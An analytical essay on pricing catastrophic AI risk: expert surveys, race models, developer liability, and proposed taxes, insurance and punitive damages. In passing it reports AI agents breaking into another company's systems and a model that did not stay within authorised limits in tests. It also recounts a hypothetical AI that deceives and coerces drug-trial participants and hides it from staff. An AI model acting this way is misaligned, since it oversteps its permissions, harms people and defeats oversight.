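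For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The average for that risk fell to 12 percent when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions.

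These percentages don't apply to an L of $80 quadrillion, because Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. BP's oil spill cost about two-thirds of that $100 billion. A 21.5 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, while the same chance of a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, is an expected loss of about $2.2 trillion.

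Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. They cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though the tournaments counted only disasters that kill at least 800 million people. Even a 0.01 percent chance implies an expected loss of at least $800 billion.

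One percent is therefore low compared with the survey estimates and high compared with the tournament estimates. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of similar events, and LeCun's estimate of zero needs as much justification as Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent.

### Jones's model of safety spending

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much the United States should spend to make it safer. In his model, there is a one-time 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's entire output removes half of the removable part, which leaves a total risk of 0.75 percent, and each further year's output halves the removable risk that remains. He values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Jones calls this case "selfish" because people count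 only their own lives.

In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent instead, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as their own.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right figure is at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

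The main result seems inconsistent with the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years uses about 1.6 years of output, or roughly $136,000 per American. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 to each American if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to include only one year of the spending but all ten years of the added safety. If it included all ten years of spending, selfish people in the main case would choose to spend nothing.

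The spending becomes worthwhile again if the calculation includes people outside the United States. At $10 million a life, the same cut in risk is worth about $270 trillion to the world's 8 billion people, and it would cost Americans about $49 trillion. Safety research may also be much cheaper than Jones assumes. Spending $310 billion would be justified by the value of American lives alone if it lowered the risk by 1 in 11,000.

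With W at $1 trillion and G at $100 billion, a developer would pay at most $3.7 billion for the cut in risk that is worth $270 trillion to the world.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

The best reason to accept a serious risk from AI is that the benefits could be enormous. In work from 2024, summarised in his August 2025 slides, Jones imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If the world produces $120 trillion a year and would otherwise grow by 2 percent, the extra output over the first eleven years comes to about $960 trillion, which is more than the $808 trillion society needs to break even at a 1 percent risk.

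But an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, and the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much less. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Jones finds that people with these preferences would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction for the faster growth. If the value of extra income falls faster than this, as most evidence suggests, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less.

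Growiec and Prettner find a much stricter limit on acceptable extinction risk. They compare a world without transformative AI, which grows at 1.75 percent a year, with one in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings rapid growth forever. If growth rises to 30 percent and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk in their more cautious version is only about 1 in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, the limit is between 5.5 and 91 percent, depending on growth and discount rates.

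The 1 in 100,000 figure depends heavily on the level of consumption below which life is not worth living. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, so someone who spends $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on just over $1 a year. Well-being would then already be so close to its maximum that no amount of wealth could add much. If the level is $1,000 a year instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 1.2 percent, close to Jones's figure.

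Medical progress raises the risk people would accept more than wealth does. In Jones's model, even people who care little about extra income would accept a 25 percent risk if AI cut death rates in half. He reasons that everyone will die of something, and a selfish person cares little whether the cause is cancer or AI. Someone with 40 years left to live loses 0.4 years, on average, from a 1 percent risk of immediate death, so AI would only have to extend that person's life by about five months to make up for it.

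This is a strong argument for building AI eventually, but a weaker one against waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean up to 30 million more deaths. If the delay also lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it saves 40 million lives in expectation. A delay that lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million, which is too few to justify it on these figures. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour delay a little more, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old.

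Someone who also counts people not yet born would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction.

### If a rival will build it anyway

A 10 percent risk was a bad bet for the shareholders in the table, but only because the firm kept its $1 trillion value if it stopped. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Suppose stopping would cut the firm's value to $400 billion. If it goes ahead and all goes well, the new models make it worth $1.1 trillion, which is $700 billion more than if it had stopped. If there is a catastrophe, it loses the $400 billion it would have kept. The probability of catastrophe at which the firm breaks even rises from about 9 percent to about 64 percent.

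The incentive is stronger if a rival would run the same risk anyway. The firm's owners lose W in a catastrophe whichever company causes it, so pW appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. This leaves (1 − p)G, which is positive whenever p is below 100 percent.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this cancellation. Two states race to deploy an AI system worth V, and deploying it costs I. With probability p, the system causes a disaster that costs each state D. In the simplest version, where the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

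State that deploys first: (1 − p)V − pD − I

State that waits: −pD

Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/(1 − p), regardless of D. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is greater than (I + pD)/(1 − p). Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose two states can each deploy an advanced AI system for $100 billion, with a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each state $20 trillion. If there is no disaster, the state that deploys first gains $1 trillion. That state expects to lose $1.2 trillion and the state that waits expects to lose $2 trillion, so both want to go first. They would do so for any gain above $111 billion, although the gamble only pays if the gain is above $2.3 trillion. Doubling the damage from a disaster raises the second threshold to about $4.6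 trillion and leaves the first unchanged, so it deters neither state and widens the range of gains for which they take a losing gamble.

The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. If both wait, neither loses anything, which is better for both than any other outcome in the example. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits. Waiting then costs an expected $2 trillion × q, and deploying is better only if q is above 60 percent. Below that, the size of the disaster deters deployment. Tan cites a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can keep to a safe path if the loss from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the paper describes the choice before a race begins, while his model starts once the race is under way.

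For a company, q can be much lower, because W is much smaller than D. With the table's figures and a 10 percent risk, the company goes ahead if it thinks a rival is more than 10 percent likely to run the same risk.

The players in Tan's model are states that suffer the disaster themselves. A company's owners have limited liability, so the model if anything understates a company's incentive to go ahead. Tan also assumes that both players' losses are equal and leaves out races with more than two players. The states in his model learn to make AI safer the longer they work on it, but he doesn't calculate when they should deploy it, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of a few months' delay.

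A developer may also believe that it is safer than its rivals. In Tan's model, this belief makes the most worried player the most eager to go first. If the rival's system has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and the firm's has a 1 percent chance, replacing the rival's system with the firm's is worth $800 trillion to society. But if both systems launch and their risks are independent, the total risk is almost 3 percent. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each thinks it may be safer than the others and should therefore stay in the race.

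### Whether a developer could pay

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. That would cover the smallest loss that the Delphi study counted as catastrophic, so the company would not be judgment-proof in every catastrophe. But if each life is valued at $10 million, the money would cover only 13,100 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and the company could pay about 1.3 percent of that.

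The company's $1 trillion value would do little to compensate victims, because most of it would vanish as soon as investors expected the claims. Suppliers might also demand payment, since the company has committed more than $800 billion to computing power through 2045. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the company would face no lawsuits.

Insurance adds little to W. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay for injuries or damage that such systems cause. A developer can still buy special cover, but no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of L.

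The law does not make up the difference between what an AI developer could lose and the harm it could cause. American AI developers, unlike nuclear plant operators under the Price-Anderson Act, do not have to carry insurance or contribute to a shared fund. Victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary state law and prove that the developer was careless or its product defective. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, a millionth of what Anthropic may be worth. In the European Union, a new directive makes producers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless, but it does not require them to have enough money to pay damages.

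Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm from its models, CBS News reports. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence of what managers believe, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger.

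An S-1 describes potential losses to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that an accident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its own business. Each company therefore has some financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, as the owners of nuclear reactors do, but only to the extent that the company itself could lose from an accident.

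### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pausing some training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. In September it paused further work on its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

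These decisions count against the claim that developers ignore danger, but a purely self-interested firm could have made them too. Agents that break into other companies expose their developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A pause can also be cheap. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks, and a training pause of that length would normally cost less because existing products keep selling.

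If a pause costs $2.6 billion, a firm with $1.1 trillion at stake should pause if doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 420. Society should want the pause even if it lowers the risk by only 1 in 31 million. The two-week pauses do not show where between those figures the companies' threshold for pausing lies, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the pauses reduced the risk.

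Shelving a model is better evidence of restraint, because it gives rivals time to catch up. It is also some evidence against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. He could reply that the break-in changed them by making a second one worse for OpenAI.

Anthropic's position fits his model more closely. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will let outside evaluators in but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its founders will keep control through a special class of share, so ordinary shareholders could not easily force them to race. The founders may sincerely want to slow down but fear that a less careful rival would take their place. But a company with no intention of slowing down could take the same position without giving anything up, as long as its rivals kept going.

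## Proposals to charge firms for risk in advance

Courts award damages after the harm, which is too late if the catastrophe has bankrupted the firm or destroyed the courts. The firm in the base example could never pay the full loss L of $80 quadrillion. But at a probability of 1 in a million, the expected loss pL is $80 billion, which a company worth $100 billion could pay before it launched. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several ways to make firms pay for such risks while they still can. The proposals differ mainly in who estimates p and when the firm pays.

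### A tax on harm the firm could not pay for

In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) propose a two-tier scheme, aimed mainly at deepwater oil wells and nuclear power. In the first tier, one lead firm is strictly liable for all the harm, with no cap, and must prove it has enough assets and insurance to pay for most accidents. For wells in the Gulf of Mexico, they suggest requiring $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after its spill. In the second tier, the government taxes the firm on the expected harm beyond those resources, p(L − W), and puts the money into a fund for victims.

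In the base example, the tax is $79,999,900,000. This lowers the firm's expected value to −$70,000,010,000, the same as society's, so the firm drops the product. If p is 1 in 100 million, the tax is $0.8 billion, and the firm goes ahead with an expected gain of $9.2 billion.

The two figures match because B equals G. If gains to customers raise B to $455 billion, society should want the product even with a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, but the firm still faces an $80 billion tax on a $10 billion gain. The firm might pass the tax on to customers if its rivals had to pay a similar one. Otherwise the government would need to add a subsidy for the benefit to other people, which it would also have to estimate.

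A high asset requirement also shuts out small firms, which may be the most efficient producers. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this drawback because firms with little to lose would otherwise rush into dangerous work. They want a threshold that is neither too high nor too low.

A harder problem is that governments know little about the risk of a particular well. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest an auction in which insurers or other oil companies bid to take on 5 percent of any harm beyond what the firm can pay. The full charge is 20 times the lowest bid. Suppose a blowout would cause $65 billion in harm and the firm can pay $20 billion. Five percent of the remaining $45 billion is $2.25 billion. A bidder who thinks the chance of a blowout is 1 in 10,000 would take on that share for $225,000, which makes the full charge $4.5 million.

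The auction works only if bidders could pay the damages they agree to cover. Five percent of $80 quadrillion is $4 quadrillion, and a bidder worth $100 billion would ignore nearly all of that because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, that bidder would accept the risk for about $100,000. Scaled up from 5 percent to the full liability, the charge to the firm would be about $2 million instead of $80 billion.

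The lowest bid also tends to come from the most optimistic bidder. Suppose three bidders who could pay put p at 1 in a billion, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The lowest bid would set the charge at $80 million, while the mean of the three estimates implies a charge of about $270 billion. Experienced bidders ask for more because they know that the winner has often underestimated the risk, but here the lowest bidder would need to ask for thousands of times more.

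### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss, a failure that did limited harm but could have been far worse. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he describes a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. As in the base example, that is a good bet for the company and a bad one for the world. Courts could not charge the company after the catastrophe itself, because nobody would be left to sue.

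In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the court awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

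An award of $2 billion is the right amount only if a failure like this was certain to reach a court. If the chance was 1 in 2, the award would have to be $4 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. For the firm in the base example, the expected harm (pL) is $80 billion. If a near miss has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the right award is $800 billion, eight times what the firm owns. The firm breaks even when its chance of losing everything is 1 in 11, so if near misses are rarer than that, no award can deter it.

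Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI and elsewhere, that liability works poorly for catastrophes that come without warning. He argues that it would not take many near misses for liability to be effective, because developers would respond to the expectation of having to pay for them. But that expectation is weak if near misses are unlikely.

Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil answers that punitive damages should be highest where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That would improve developers' incentives, but courts would have to estimate how closely the two risks are connected as well as how big the larger one is.

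American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them exceed ordinary damages by a large multiple. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil doubts that courts will change this themselves and thinks legislatures should.

Critics also worry that juries would award very different amounts. Weil thinks this matters little if the awards are right on average. A firm that cares only about expected value has the same incentive whether juries always award $2 billion or award $1 billion half the time and $3 billion the other half, provided it can pay the larger sum.

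### Fees based on a survey of experts

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that developers facing such juries might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety. He proposes charging them before each large training run instead. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to join a government programme covering claims from a disaster. The government would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities. If the experts put the chance of extinction at 1 in a million, the fee would be about $80 billion, the same as the two-tier tax. Trout notes that the government could not pay after an extinction either, but the fee would still deter developers.

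He wants the fee to depend on risk because the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants depended only on maximum power output, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully.

The survey would include the developers, who know most about their own systems but have an obvious reason to understate the danger. To reward honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the experts will choose each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

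Score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40 percent of experts say the risk is above 1 in a million, but on average (using a geometric mean) they predicted that only 25 percent would. Each expert who said "above" scores ln(40/25), or 0.47. The other 60 percent said "below", against an average prediction of 75 percent, so each of them scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The government pays experts according to their scores, and they also earn something for accurate predictions.

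Nobody knows the shares when answering, so an expert has to guess which answer will be surprisingly common, and her best clue is her own evidence. If she has seen worrying test results, she will think it more likely that others have too. She will therefore expect "above", her honest answer, to be more common than people without that evidence would predict. An expert with reassuring evidence has the same reason to say "below". Honesty is each expert's best strategy as long as she expects most of the others to be honest too.

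Prelec's proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is doubtful for AI, where experts seem to form two groups that interpret the same evidence differently. The method also stops working if everyone knows in advance how the others will answer. If all the experts know that 40 percent will say "above", they predict 40 percent, and every answer scores ln(1), which is zero. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, but researchers already publish surveys about AI risk. Even when the method works, it rewards experts for saying what they believe, and they may all be wrong. Trout says early studies are encouraging but the method needs more tests.

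A developer could also save far more by understating the risk than it would be likely to receive for answering honestly. If the fee depends on the average of 100 answers, a developer that answers zero instead of 1 in a million saves $800 million on an $80 billion fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to understate the risk, but it could raise its rivals' fees by overstating theirs. He also suggests making sure most of the experts are independent, fining developers heavily for colluding, and rewarding people who report them.

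Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would top up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing to a project that got $4 million from a single developer. The top-up encourages developers to pay for research that helps all of them, which each would otherwise prefer to leave to the others.

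### Shared liability among AI firms

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer did more harm than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying more. He models this on state funds that make insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. The Price-Anderson Act creates a similar arrangement for the American nuclear industry but caps each reactor owner's contribution.

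Suppose there are five equally risky developers worth $100 billion each, and one does $400 billion of harm. It could pay only a quarter of that on its own. With shared liability, the other four pay $75 billion each and the victims receive the full amount. If the chance of this accident was 1 in 1,000, the other four had a combined expected loss of $300 million, so they had good reason to spend money on preventing it. Friedman hopes that developers would therefore monitor one another and share their safety tools.

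Sharing the liability changes almost nothing for extinction. The five firms together can lose $500 billion, which is 1/160,000 of L. If the chance of extinction is 1 in a million, their combined expected loss is $500,000. They could not pay for a severe pandemic either. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 32 times what the five firms own.

A developer might take more risks if other firms will pay part of the damages. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others should pay nothing until the responsible firm has spent everything it has. The firm then loses $100 billion with or without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful is unchanged. He worries that this rule could destroy a firm on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he considers exceptions in which the other firms' contributions might be loans that the firm has to repay.

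Friedman suggests estimating each firm's riskiness from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These measure a firm's size better than its safety, so a developer that made its model safer without making it smaller would owe just as much. Trout found the same fault in the nuclear fees.

The money might also run short when victims needed it. A disaster at one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. If the other four firms lost half their value, they would have only $200 billion towards their $300 billion bill.

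### Compulsory insurance for pathogen research

In 2012, scientists made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. They hoped to improve surveillance and vaccines, but critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. The US government later paused funding for such experiments and commissioned a study that quantified the risk of an accident but not the experiments' benefits.

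*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes making these laboratories strictly liable for accidents and requiring them to buy insurance. The premium would count as part of the cost of a research grant, so funders could compare a project with others in the usual way, without putting a price on discoveries not yet made. The government would increase research budgets to cover the premiums, since it already bears most of the cost of an outbreak.

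Suppose an experiment has a 1 in a million chance of causing a pandemic that costs $16 trillion. A fair premium for full cover would be $16 million, so the funder would have to decide whether the results are worth that much on top of salaries and equipment. Using a weaker strain that was a tenth as likely to cause a pandemic would save $14.4 million.

Without strict liability, a laboratory may pay nothing for the harm it causes. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, England, caused by badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of infected livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

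Insurers might refuse to sell the policies. A couple of leaders in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, told Pielke that they could cover this research, but not losses large enough to threaten their own companies (*How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*). The entire reinsurance market had $638 billion of capital in 2022, about 4 percent of a $16 trillion loss. Even if reinsurers committed all of it to one experiment, the fair premium would be $638,000, and about $15.4 million of expected harm would remain uncovered.

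Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that governments could cap the liability and subsidise the models insurers need to estimate the risk. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the expected harm and charge the laboratory directly. This would work even if nobody could trace an outbreak to its source. But unlike an insurer, the public body would not lose its own money if it misjudged the risk, and politicians might influence its estimates.

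Pielke would treat a refusal to insure as a strong sign that the research is too dangerous. That is a poor test, because insurers refuse to cover very large losses however unlikely they are. They would refuse to cover a project with a 1 in a trillion chance of killing everyone, even though its expected loss is only $80,000.

Compulsory insurance has a similar limit for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, while Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, could pay either amount itself. Insurance would therefore help victims of smaller developers most. Weil values compulsory insurance because a manager who sees no danger would have to persuade a more cautious insurer before launching.

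Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. Investors put up cash in return for high interest and lose the cash if a specified disaster happens, so the money is already there when victims need it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that such bonds would be hard to sell for AI, because assessing the risk would be expensive and developers know far more about it than investors do.

Both papers on pathogen research say that governments should avoid punishing laboratories for reporting accidents and near misses, because others can learn from them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report. Weil's proposal conflicts with this advice because it makes near misses extremely expensive, which gives developers a strong reason to hide them. A near miss would be difficult to hide if people had been hurt, as in his drug trial, but easy to hide if staff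 caught the problem before it hurt anyone.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the government charges the firm in the base example for a risk of 1 in a million, when the true risk is 1 in 100 million. The firm gives up the product, and society loses an expected gain of $9.2 billion. If the government makes the opposite mistake, it charges $0.8 billion, the firm goes ahead, and society has an expected loss of $70 billion.

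The second mistake costs more than seven times as much as the first. A government choosing between the two charges should therefore pick the higher one unless it is at least 88 percent sure that the lower probability is right. Basing the charge on the mean of p has the same effect. If there is a 12 percent chance that p is 1 in a million, the mean is about 1 in 8 million and the charge is about $10 billion, which is the firm's whole gain.

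Some errors in estimating the risk do not change the firm's decision about whether to launch. If the true risk is 1 in a million and the government charges for half that, the firm would owe $40 billion and would still decide not to launch.

The charge must be more precise if it is also meant to make firms careful. Suppose p is 1 in 100 million and better equipment would halve it, saving society $400 million in expected harm. If the firm's charge falls by the same amount, the firm will pay up to $400 million for the equipment. If the government instead charges every firm in the industry the same amount, the equipment is worth only about $550 to the firm, because the firm still ignores nearly all of L.

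### Charges compared with direct rules

Under a direct rule, the government requires a firm to install a device, pass a test or stop doing something, and does not need to work out an exact price for the risk. For example, a regulator could have required BP to fit the extra centralizers without knowing the overall chance of a blowout. But it would still have had to judge that they reduced the risk enough to justify the delay.

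Weil argues that a regulator needs to know more than a court does, because the regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong and know which precautions work. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so no list of rules could guarantee their safety. A firm that followed every rule would also have little reason to look for better precautions, whereas one that paid for its risk would keep looking.

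Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that American regulators earn much less than the industry's engineers, know less about the work and face political pressure. They would keep safety inspections but have regulators focus on setting asset requirements and taxes. Farquhar and colleagues object to fixed rules about which experiments are too dangerous, because more important research can justify more risk.

These are good reasons to let firms choose their own precautions, but they also count against charges. A regulator that cannot tell which precautions work also cannot tell which firms deserve a lower charge. Weil doubts that anyone can yet assess an AI system's risk before its release well enough to tax it accurately, so he prefers to wait for a near miss. When a precaution is cheap and plainly useful, a rule requiring it is simpler than a charge. When the risk is very high, a charge amounts to a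 ban because no firm could pay it. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, the charge would be $800 trillion.

When a firm has misjudged its own risk, an advance charge has an advantage over rules and lawsuits because it shows the firm someone else's estimate. BP's staff probably did not realise how likely a blowout was. A charge of $6.5 million, for a 1 in 10,000 risk of $65 billion in harm, would have given its managers an outside estimate of the probability before they drilled.

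Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments already have the staff and auditors to collect taxes, and could spend the revenue on overseeing AI. They regard taxes as an addition to other rules, and warn that companies may move to countries with lower taxes. If a developer moved abroad to avoid an $80 billion charge and launched the same product there, the government would lose the revenue and its citizens would face the same one-in-a-million risk of death. A developer could avoid a domestic safety rule in the same way.
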